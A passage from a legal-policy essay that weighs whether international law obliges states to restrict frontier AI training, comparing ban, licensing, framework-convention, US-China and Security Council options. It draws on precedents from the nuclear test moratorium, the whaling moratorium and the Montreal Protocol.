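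A state would have trouble claiming that it didn't know about the danger. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm. A White House research plan from the same year listed existential risk among the long-term dangers of AI. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article on the events of September 2026, quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. One researcher's estimate doesn't establish the probability, but it is relevant to what a government ought to know. A tribunal could quite easily find that the general danger was foreseeable, though it would find it much harder to decide which training runs create that danger.

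Whether the duty extends to people abroad is contested. The Covenant requires each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee interprets this to include people elsewhere whose lives the state's activities affect directly and foreseeably, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of cross-border environmental damage in 2017. The United States rejects the Committee's interpretation. The European Court of Human Rights declined to go so far in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), where young people in Portugal had sued 32 other states over their emissions.

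This dispute matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack whose victims all live in another country. Extinction would threaten Americans too, so the American government would owe them the same protection even if it owed foreigners nothing. For extinction, the Covenant's reach therefore mainly affects who may complain.

A bigger gap is that China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. Few lawyers would dispute that custom prohibits arbitrary killing. But the argument about AI depends on the detailed preventive duties that the Committee and the regional courts have developed from their own treaties, and it is less clear that custom includes those duties.

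### The duty to prevent harm across borders

A separate argument relies on the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, not on human rights. The duty developed from cases such as *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Arbitrators had already held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms in the United States. The duty is one of conduct, so a state that took proper care has met it even if harm follows.

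The ICJ gave its fullest recent account of the duty to prevent harm in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, which came out after the article by Druzin and colleagues. The judges held unanimously that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system from activities under their jurisdiction or control. What a state must do depends on its capabilities, the available science and accepted international standards, and more serious risks call for greater care. The Court called the standard for climate change stringent. It also said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, and that states must not delay preventive measures because the science is uncertain. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts usually treat them as good evidence of the law.

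The opinion supports the modest version of the argument for a duty on AI, because the Court used precaution as a guide for applying other rules. But the Court did not announce a general principle that covers every dangerous technology, which weakens the case.

The opinion did not discuss AI either, so applying it to training runs means arguing by analogy. Parts of that analogy are well supported. *Corfu Channel* concerned naval mines, so the underlying duty is older and wider than environmental law. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover harm to people and property as well as the environment. They also define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is almost exactly how people who worry about AI describe its risks.

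But the same articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The Commission wanted to exclude effects such as those of one country's monetary policy on another. The articles would probably cover an AI that helped someone make a pathogen, but probably not one that emptied foreign bank accounts. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify because it harmed computer systems and data.

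Governments have had a similar argument about cyber operations. Some say that a state must stop harmful operations it knows others are running from its territory. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace, and the United States has voiced similar doubts. Both countries have large AI laboratories and would presumably say the same about AI.

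Another difference is that the ICJ's analysis of climate change could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, and on a temperature goal that states had agreed. AI has no scientific body of comparable standing and no agreed limit. A court could still ask whether a state had assessed the danger, supervised its developers and responded to credible warnings, but it would have little basis for ruling that training with 10²⁴ FLOP was lawful and training with 10²⁵ was not.

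General international law points fairly clearly to a duty of care that covers AI where the feared harm is physical and grave. Whether the stringent climate standard also applies to AI is much more doubtful.

### Caution about the costs of halting

Critics of precaution object that it considers the risks of a technology but not its benefits. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain while experts do not agree that an existential risk exists, so regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warned in 2019 that precautionary rules based on exaggerated fears would slow growth and social progress.

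Druzin and colleagues reply that by the time regulators have conclusive evidence, they may have lost the chance to act. They compare regulators to the small island states in the 1991 climate talks. The states' representative said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues also distinguish cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, which means states choose the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, without first having to show that the protection is worth its price.

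Their third reply cites Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws of Fear* is a standard source for critics of precaution. Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle accepts a large margin of safety where a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. This is a fair answer to people who cite him against all regulation of extreme AI risk.

It doesn't get as far as a halt, however, because a halt can cost lives as well. Take some invented figures. Suppose a two-year halt delays medical advances that would have saved 500,000 lives a year, and so costs a million lives. With eight billion people alive, the halt saves more of them than it costs, on average, if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

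1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125%

or one in 8,000. Anyone who takes Hubinger's estimate seriously will think this a very low bar. But the figure that matters is the *change* in risk that the halt brings about, and that could be negative. If one large state ignored the halt, the least careful developer might end up ahead. Precaution can't tell a government which of two uncertain catastrophes to guard against, and critics are right to press the point.

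The emphasis on cost-effectiveness also weakens the case for a moratorium. If licensing and compulsory testing would give the same protection as a halt at lower cost, a state that follows the Rio formula should choose them. Advocates of a halt therefore have to show that no milder measure would work. Many of them believe this because nobody can yet test reliably for the dangers they fear, but it is a claim about the state of safety research, and legal argument can't establish it.

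### Regulating is less than halting

In *Budayeva* and similar cases, the European Court of Human Rights says states must regulate dangerous activities through rules on licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, but it leaves each government considerable freedom over the means. A country that licensed large training runs and enforced the licence conditions would have a strong defence, much stronger than that of a country with no rules. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, so they do not claim that states must halt training.

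A strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity, who must first show that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 UN resolution, applies this rule to activities whose harmful effects people do not fully understand. Druzin and colleagues think the rule suits AI because developers hold most of the relevant information. They would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the adverse effects. Read literally, this would bar nearly every large model from the market, since the models' inner workings are still opaque to their developers. It would not restrict training, however, because the proposal concerns placing products on the market.

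The paper concedes that this version lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ rejected it in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on their shared river, at least as a reading of the treaty between those two states. The paper also cites the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires its parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain *uses* of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This provision does not require them to stop training.

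Druzin and colleagues cite two orders from the Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that show what a court may need before it will halt an activity. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. Although scientists disagreed about the stock, the Tribunal called for "prudence and caution" and told Japan to stop the extra fishing unless the other two countries agreed to it or Japan counted the catch against its quota. In 2001 Ireland asked the Tribunal to suspend the start-up of Britain's MOX nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The Tribunal again invoked prudence and caution, but it refused the suspension and ordered the two governments to cooperate and exchange information.

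The cases differed in urgency and evidence, and both orders were provisional. An arbitral panel later revoked the tuna order for lack of jurisdiction. In the tuna case, the three fishing states had already agreed on quotas, so the Tribunal could hold them to those numbers, but Britain and Ireland had not agreed on any limit for the plant. AI training has no agreed limit today either, so a judge who wanted to order restraint would have to invent one.

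Existing law contains something like a short pause. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that finds a risk of significant cross-border harm should notify the states likely to be affected, and should not authorise the activity while it waits up to six months for their response. For an extinction risk, that means notifying every other state. However, the articles are not a treaty, and governments have not accepted all their procedures as customary law. The articles also give the other states a right to be consulted, but no veto.

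### What lawyers could do with the existing duties

The weaker reading of precaution, which permits restrictions without requiring them, may be more useful. A state that barred certain AI imports or services could face a claim under trade law. Druzin and colleagues note that WTO rulings let a government act in good faith on a minority scientific view from qualified and respected sources. France successfully defended a ban on asbestos in 2001, but the European Union lost a case over hormone-treated beef in 1998 because it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. A government that plans to restrict AI should therefore do a risk assessment first and publish it.

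Enforcing a duty to restrict would be harder. The Human Rights Committee can't compel governments to follow its views, and it can't hear individuals' complaints against the United States. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general compulsory jurisdiction, so a lawsuit against either for failing to regulate AI would need some other basis for consent. A breach would still have legal consequences without a court, which a later section discusses. The UN General Assembly could instead request an advisory opinion from the ICJ by majority vote, as it did on climate after a campaign led by Vanuatu. But the opinion could set back advocates of a moratorium, because the Court might say only that states must cooperate and assess risks.

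Koh and Walton base their call for international regulation on warnings from technology companies' own leaders. That call could be right even if the law does not already oblige every state to regulate. Koh has also worked on extending old rules to new technology. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, he belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers formed during the Covid pandemic. The group has issued several statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 leading figures in the field, and it plans to address AI.

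In its first statement, in 2020, the group said that a state must take feasible measures to stop a cyber operation against hospitals abroad if it knows or should know that the operation is coming from its territory. In a similar statement on AI, the group could say that governments must assess large training runs, supervise the developers and warn other states of serious danger. The group would have no authority to set a compute threshold, which only states can do by agreement.

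## Should the agreement be a ban, a licensing system or a framework convention?

Only states can set a limit on training, so they must also choose its legal form, which determines when anyone would have to stop. An immediate ban halts large training runs on the day it enters into force. A licensing treaty halts a run only after someone finds a problem with it, and a framework convention usually halts nothing until states agree on a later protocol.

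Campaigners have mostly neglected the choice between a ban, a licensing system and a framework convention. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI complain that most proposals for new AI institutions rely on loose analogies with existing bodies and leave out the design of the treaty.

### A halt now, or the power to halt later

Under the ban drafts, each party must prevent every training run above the limit, and nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Aaron Scher, lead author of the November 2025 draft, explained the reasoning three months earlier in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025). He said the world needs time to develop safe ways of building AI, and conceded that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Under a flat limit, they would avoid most of that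 judgement, but benign models would be stopped too.

States could instead prepare for a shutdown but carry it out only if the evidence of danger grows stronger. The annotations to *If Anyone Builds It* advise against this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a ban and those of licensing is about whether a clear warning would come in time.

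Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten think that states can act on warnings. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* they propose a "conditional" treaty that works as follows:

1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, set a compute threshold and revise it.
2. Above the threshold, an institute tests the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and management.
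3. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the state must make sure that development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Unlike several other proposals, it has no exemption for a joint international laboratory.

The proposal's third step doesn't settle what happens when the institutes can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which will probably be the usual case. It calls for them to be convinced that the model does not pose such a risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. Scholefield and her co-authors themselves quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model can answer hard questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Negotiators would need to decide whether doubt requires a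 pause, which would make the conditional treaty close to a ban, or allows training to continue, in which case the treaty would rarely stop anything.

Another weakness is that each country would largely judge its own companies. The most revealing tests require security clearances and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and other institutes would have to accept its results. American and Chinese officials would then each decide whether training in their own country continues.

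The conditional treaty has the advantage of resembling what governments already do. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes how American authorities use export controls to decide which models are available to the public and which only to approved users. He reports that China is moving toward similar restrictions on its most capable models. But both governments adopted these controls partly out of fear of each other, and the controls apply to access to finished models, so extending them to training would be a large step.

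James Baker of the Institute for Law & AI also leans toward allowing development under conditions. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) suggests that a treaty on AI development could require states to notify the other parties before large training runs, or to get their approval. He thinks the treaty would also need a route for safe development to continue above any threshold, because of AI's expected benefits. A ban with no such route would have to be justified by the claim that nobody can yet tell which development is safe.

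### A framework first, limits later

In a framework convention, states agree first on general duties and institutions and leave the details to protocols. A state can ratify the convention without accepting the limits in later protocols. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of March 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

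Villalobos and Maas admit that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They still think one may be the most tractable solution for AI, if it is a hybrid with a wide scope and firm duties on matters where states already converge. Scholefield and her co-authors advise listing the planned protocols in the convention itself, with a timetable for negotiating them. They also advise setting up the verification system, and an institution to run it, at the start. Access to markets and a share in AI's benefits would encourage states to join.

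The advice is sensible, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants a moratorium, because governments do not agree on halting training. In the autumn of 2026 many of them did agree on testing models before deployment and sharing incident reports, so a hybrid convention would probably make those duties firm and leave a halt to a protocol that the United States and China could decline to join. The drafters could avoid this by putting the halt in the convention itself, but then they would need the same consent as for an immediate ban.

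Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a convention with nine possible protocols. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the proposal would forbid development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. This threshold has no numerical value and depends on judgement, so applying it would require the same kind of authority as a conditional treaty.

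### An agency with red lines

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in his 2021 article *Weapons of Mass Disruption*. The agency would coordinate national regulation and enforce a few global "red lines". His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and tries to prevent military ones.

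An AI agency would need binding rules to enforce, either in its founding treaty or in another one, because creating an agency does not by itself oblige states to stop anything. States approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, but most of them accepted a general duty not to acquire nuclear weapons only through the NPT of 1968.

The content of the red lines matters as much. If one of them forbade AI that people cannot control, a government would have trouble applying it before a training run, when the model's abilities are still unknown. The agency would probably also need a compute threshold, and somebody would have to decide who may change it. The precedent suggests that setting up the agency could be slow, since Baker counts more than ten years from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the IAEA's statute.

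### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

An agreement between the United States and China could be much quicker, because only two governments would have to agree on the text. It would bind both from whatever date they chose, and if it included a halt, it would cover most of the world's leading laboratories. Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that neither power can fully address the risks alone. He also thinks international organisations may lose influence over AI, partly because the Trump administration rejects global governance of it.

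So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk. In September 2026 American officials proposed a dialogue in which each side would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government referred to exchanging views on risks and benefits and jointly preventing misuse. These are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to prevent misunderstandings between rivals. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts and concludes that the measures are not arms control, since they include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development.

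In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. After the Shenzhen meeting later that month, which also produced the unwritten understanding on military AI, Trump said that he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms. In the same press conference, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, he said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. If he did, a training limit would need to cover fewer countries.

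None of these results obliges anyone to stop a training run. Specialists disagree about whether the dialogue should try to constrain AI development. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to lead to safety agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* opposes making such constraints a goal of the talks.

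Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten to throttle Chinese AI to obtain mutual limits. A moratorium could easily raise this objection, because if both countries stopped training but continued to use their existing models, the one with the better models would keep its advantage for as long as the halt lasted.

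A bilateral treaty would not bind other states, and a developer might move to one of them. Baker suggests that a small group of states should commit to a global regime and open its agreement to every state willing to accept the controls. He cites the 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included a pledge to work for a global prohibition. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993.

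### Is restraint rational for both powers?

Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly, who both teach law at American universities, made the case for restraint in two articles for the website Just Security in November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

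A hypothetical example shows why the two claims belong together. Suppose each government values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and each gets 1 instead of 3.

But suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds. Now restraint is the best reply to restraint. A government that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* expects 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should hold back if

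3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, if *p* > 1/2

Two governments that both prefer restraint may still race if they don't trust each other enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

Verification can help in the prisoner's dilemma as well. Suppose inspectors detect a secret training run with probability *q*, and the other side then resumes the race, which reduces the cheater's payoff to 1. Cheating is now worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 from honest restraint once *q* exceeds one third. Imperfect inspection can therefore be enough to deter cheating, but the calculation fails if a secret run produces a decisive lead before anyone discovers it.

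Governments may disagree about what they would gain or lose from an agreement. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is, because two rivals who get the technology at about the same time keep the existing balance of power. A country that believes it is well ahead has less reason to accept a truce, and some American officials believe the United States is well ahead.

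Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because the rule of law backs treaties in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers did not. Outsiders cannot easily know what China intends, but the difference between the two legal systems is real. That difference is a strong objection to a treaty under which each government polices its own laboratories, but a weaker one to a treaty that puts foreign inspectors in the data centres.

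Others doubt that the United States needs an agreement at all. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not closely follow American ones. If American companies released models later, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy, so much of the lead could survive. Limits on compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. This is a good argument for slowing down before any treaty exists, but a much weaker one for a full halt, because a lead of months would not outlast a moratorium of several years.

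### The Security Council

The UN Security Council could impose a halt on all UN members without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. It would be relying on general powers under the UN Charter, which does not mention AI. The Council would have to determine under Article 39 that large training runs threaten international peace, and then decide that states must prevent such runs. Article 25 obliges members to carry out such decisions, and under Article 103 this obligation prevails over their obligations under other treaties. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

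The UN Security Council can act fast when its five permanent members agree. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. In April 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups. A resolution on AI could likewise require every state to forbid companies from training models above a threshold.

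When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, several governments objected that fifteen states were legislating for the whole world, and they would object again. A more serious problem is that the permanent members write the rules with their own interests in mind. Resolution 1540 did not restrict their nuclear arsenals. A similar resolution on AI could restrain private companies but leave government laboratories free to continue, so the race would shift to those laboratories. Covering them too would require the consent of the United States and China, which a bilateral treaty would also need.

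### Promises without a treaty

A political commitment is the easiest kind of agreement to reach. Leaders can make one at a single summit, usually without parliamentary approval, and any number of them can sign. It creates no legal duty to stop training, so a government that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps retaliation, but no claim for breach of a treaty.

The line between a promise and a treaty is not always clear. In 1994 the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude one. The Court considered the wording of the minutes and the circumstances of their signing. By contrast, the US and Chinese governments each issued their own account of their September talks, and the two accounts differ.

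A state can even bind itself unilaterally. In 1974 the ICJ held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If a president announced in similarly clear terms that his country would not allow any training run above a stated size, a court might treat the announcement as binding too. Most leaders would attach conditions to avoid being bound this way.

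| Instrument | Duty to stop training | Speed | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | Yes, above the limit, once in force | Probably years, unless few ratifications suffice | The US and China, then most other states | Stops safe training too, so consent is hard to get |
| Conditional treaty | Only when auditors find an unacceptable risk | Audits could begin early under national law | The US, China and other states with developers | Tests cannot yet show that a model is safe |
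| Framework convention | Usually none before a protocol | From convention to first protocol, two and a half years for ozone and more than five for climate | Many states, and each again for the protocol | States can join and skip the limits |
| Agency with red lines | Only if a treaty makes the lines binding | More than ten years for the IAEA | A broad membership | Hard to apply a red line before training |
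| US–China agreement | Yes, if the text includes a halt | Possibly months | Two governments | Does not bind third states |
| Security Council resolution | Yes, for all UN members | Weeks or months | Nine Council members, with no veto | Permanent members can exempt themselves |
| Political commitment | None | One summit | Whoever signs | Nobody can claim a legal breach |

### Would a ban be fair to countries without an AI industry?

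A country with no large AI company loses nothing today by promising not to train large models, but it gives up the chance to do so later. If existing models remain in use, as the 2025 drafts allow, companies in the United States and China keep theirs while everyone else loses the right to train models to match them. Baker adds that people in the Global South may be the least likely to gain economically from AI, though they would share the harm if it went wrong. He concludes that an agreement made without them would lack legitimacy, and that other states might then refuse to join.

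His answer is a "dual mandate" like that of the NPT, which promises states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear energy. Leading AI states would give the others access to the most advanced systems for public services and development, and help them use these systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a suggestion that this could appeal to the leading states too, by enlarging their market.

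The bargain is harder to strike under a ban than under licensing, because a ban produces no new large models to share. Countries could still share existing models, specialised systems below the threshold, and money. Negotiators could not copy the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals, because if even one country had ten extra years to train large models, developers would want to move there. The agreement would have to achieve fairness through payments, access and votes in the governing body, but the November 2025 draft gives ordinary parties no votes.

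Fairness can also be an argument *for* a ban. A country with no AI industry bears part of the risk from training abroad, but gets little of the profit and has no say in the decision. If the danger is as great as the drafters believe, a ban protects that country while requiring it to give up very little. This argument depends on how likely the danger is, and governments that consider it unlikely will ask for compensation.

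### The right to benefit from science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. China is a party to it, but the United States has signed without ratifying. A critic of a moratorium could argue that it would delay new medicines and other benefits for everyone and forbid research that has harmed nobody.

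However, Article 4 allows a state to restrict the right by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In General Comment 25 of 2020, the committee of experts that monitors the Covenant said that restrictions must be proportionate and that a state with several effective means must choose the least restrictive. The committee also endorsed precaution where unacceptable harm is scientifically plausible but uncertain. Like the Human Rights Committee's comments, this one does not bind states, and it does not discuss a halt to AI training.

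These principles support some of the drafts' restrictions better than others. A temporary limit on the largest training runs would be fairly easy to defend, since people could still use existing models and most scientists never train anything near that size. Miotti's ban on possessing large models would need a stronger justification because it takes away existing benefits. The research restrictions in the 2025 drafts are the hardest to defend, especially the category that covers AI paradigms beyond machine learning. A careful drafter would narrow the list of restricted research and require regular review. Governments would also have to explain why licensing would not protect people equally well.

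### Many institutions instead of one treaty

Some researchers think arguing over the best treaty is a waste of time. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point to rivalry between the great powers, different approaches to regulation in the United States, China and the EU, and the painstaking work of negotiation and ratification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises their alternative, a "regime complex" in which different groups of states take part in different institutions. States would start with declarations, shared norms and non-binding agreements, which might lead to treaties. Klein and Patrick compare this to climate policy, which has treaties, scientific bodies, UN agencies and smaller clubs.

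This is clearly right as a description of what governments are doing, and the declarations of autumn 2026 fit it well. Scholefield and her co-authors reply that the risks are too severe, and spread too easily across borders, for voluntary measures to be enough. They also cite a finding by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms, which declarations lack.

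The comparison with climate is also limited, because each country's cut in emissions helps a little even if others do nothing, while a moratorium on superintelligence could fail because of a single large laboratory outside it. A regime complex can still supply the testing standards, incident reports and scientific advice that a halt would need. But at least one agreement within the complex would have to bind every state able to carry out the largest training runs, which today means above all the United States and China.

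## What do earlier moratoria and bans show?

States have agreed several times to halt an activity that some of them wanted to continue. Advocates of an AI treaty mostly cite nuclear arms control, but a lawyer can learn at least as much from the whaling moratorium and the ozone treaty, which restrain private industries as an AI treaty would. Few international lawyers have compared these cases with AI training in detail, so most of the comparisons here draw directly on the history and on general treaty law.

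### A nuclear halt without a treaty

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this put the American government under great political pressure. That summer Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that an inspection system could detect tests. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) then offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He was prepared to renew the suspension each year if inspections were working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

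Britain suspended its tests too. The moratorium's only legal basis was these parallel announcements, and it nearly collapsed in its first week. The Soviet Union tested again after the negotiations opened on 31 October, and Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its offer. He continued the suspension anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped. Time magazine reported that in 1959 he extended it by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. He then let the promise lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he considered the country "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance.

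The United States did not test for another twenty months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, none of the three powers conducted a full-scale test for nearly three years. For more than half of that time, the United States had promised only to give notice before testing. Presumably neither side wanted the blame for resuming first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed the new Kennedy administration to test in 1961, but Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

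The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever. It had prepared in secret for months, which the moratorium did not forbid. American laboratories had openly continued weapons research. Los Alamos ran dozens of nuclear experiments that each released less energy than a pound of TNT, which the government did not count as tests. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later cited French testing among its reasons to resume. Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, said he had no intention of accepting another indefinite moratorium, and a treaty followed later that year.

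During the halt in testing, each side could expect to detect a large test by the other and respond within weeks. AI training is much harder to detect, because satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. The freedom to prepare would also matter more for AI. If a halt covered only training and lasted three years, while the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers would end up with 2³ = 8 times as much hardware, and a run that would have taken 80 days would take 10. Several years of progress might then arrive in a few months, much as the Soviet tests did. The 2025 drafts aim to prevent this by monitoring chips and restricting research, neither of which is part of a voluntary pause like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026.

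### Whaling, with two ways out

The commercial whaling moratorium has a firmer legal basis. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946 lets a commission of its parties change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. In 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It also promised to review the decision by 1990. The limits are still zero because changing them takes another three-quarters majority.

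Under the whaling convention, a government that objects to a new limit within 90 days is not bound by it, and the other governments then get extra time to object. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened to reduce Japanese fishing rights in American waters. Norway kept its objection and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993, in compliance with the convention. The right to object made it easier to adopt a strict rule, but it exempted the states whose restraint mattered most. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let the United States or China accept the treaty's institutions but reject its compute threshold.

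Japan instead continued whaling under Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research and sell the meat. Australia took Japan to the ICJ in 2010 over its Southern Ocean programme, which aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, decided on 31 March 2014, the International Court of Justice held that a state's own view of its purpose does not settle whether a whaling programme is research. The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims. Japan had taken about 3,600 minke whales under the programme but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and it had barely studied whether non-lethal methods would be enough. The judges found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes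 of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Japan obeyed the Court's judgment. The next year it started a smaller research whaling programme and excluded disputes about marine life from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The most likely counterpart to Article VIII in an AI treaty is an exception for safety research, because a developer can describe almost any large training run as an attempt to learn how to make AI safe. The Court's test would work quite well here. An agency could ask why the research needs 10²⁵ FLOP when a smaller model might answer the same question, and whether earlier runs produced the promised results. But the Court took almost four years to rule, and it had jurisdiction only because both states had accepted it in advance. A training run can finish in a few months,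 so somebody would have to apply the test before the run started.

The whaling moratorium was also easier to adopt because whaling was a small industry with shrinking markets by the 1980s, and most of the states that voted to stop it had little to lose. AI training is a large and growing industry, so states that agreed to stop it would have much to lose.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these precedents. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol originally required parties to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties replaced this target with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

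The parties could move quickly because they can tighten the controls by majority vote. Such an adjustment takes effect six months after notification, and states don't have to ratify it and can't opt out. This procedure is much closer than the whaling convention's to what a treaty with a falling compute threshold would need. But an adjustment can cover only chemicals that the Protocol already lists. To restrict a new group of chemicals in 2016, the parties needed an amendment that each state had to ratify. An AI treaty built the same way could lower its training limit quickly but would be slow to add a limit on something else, such as the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

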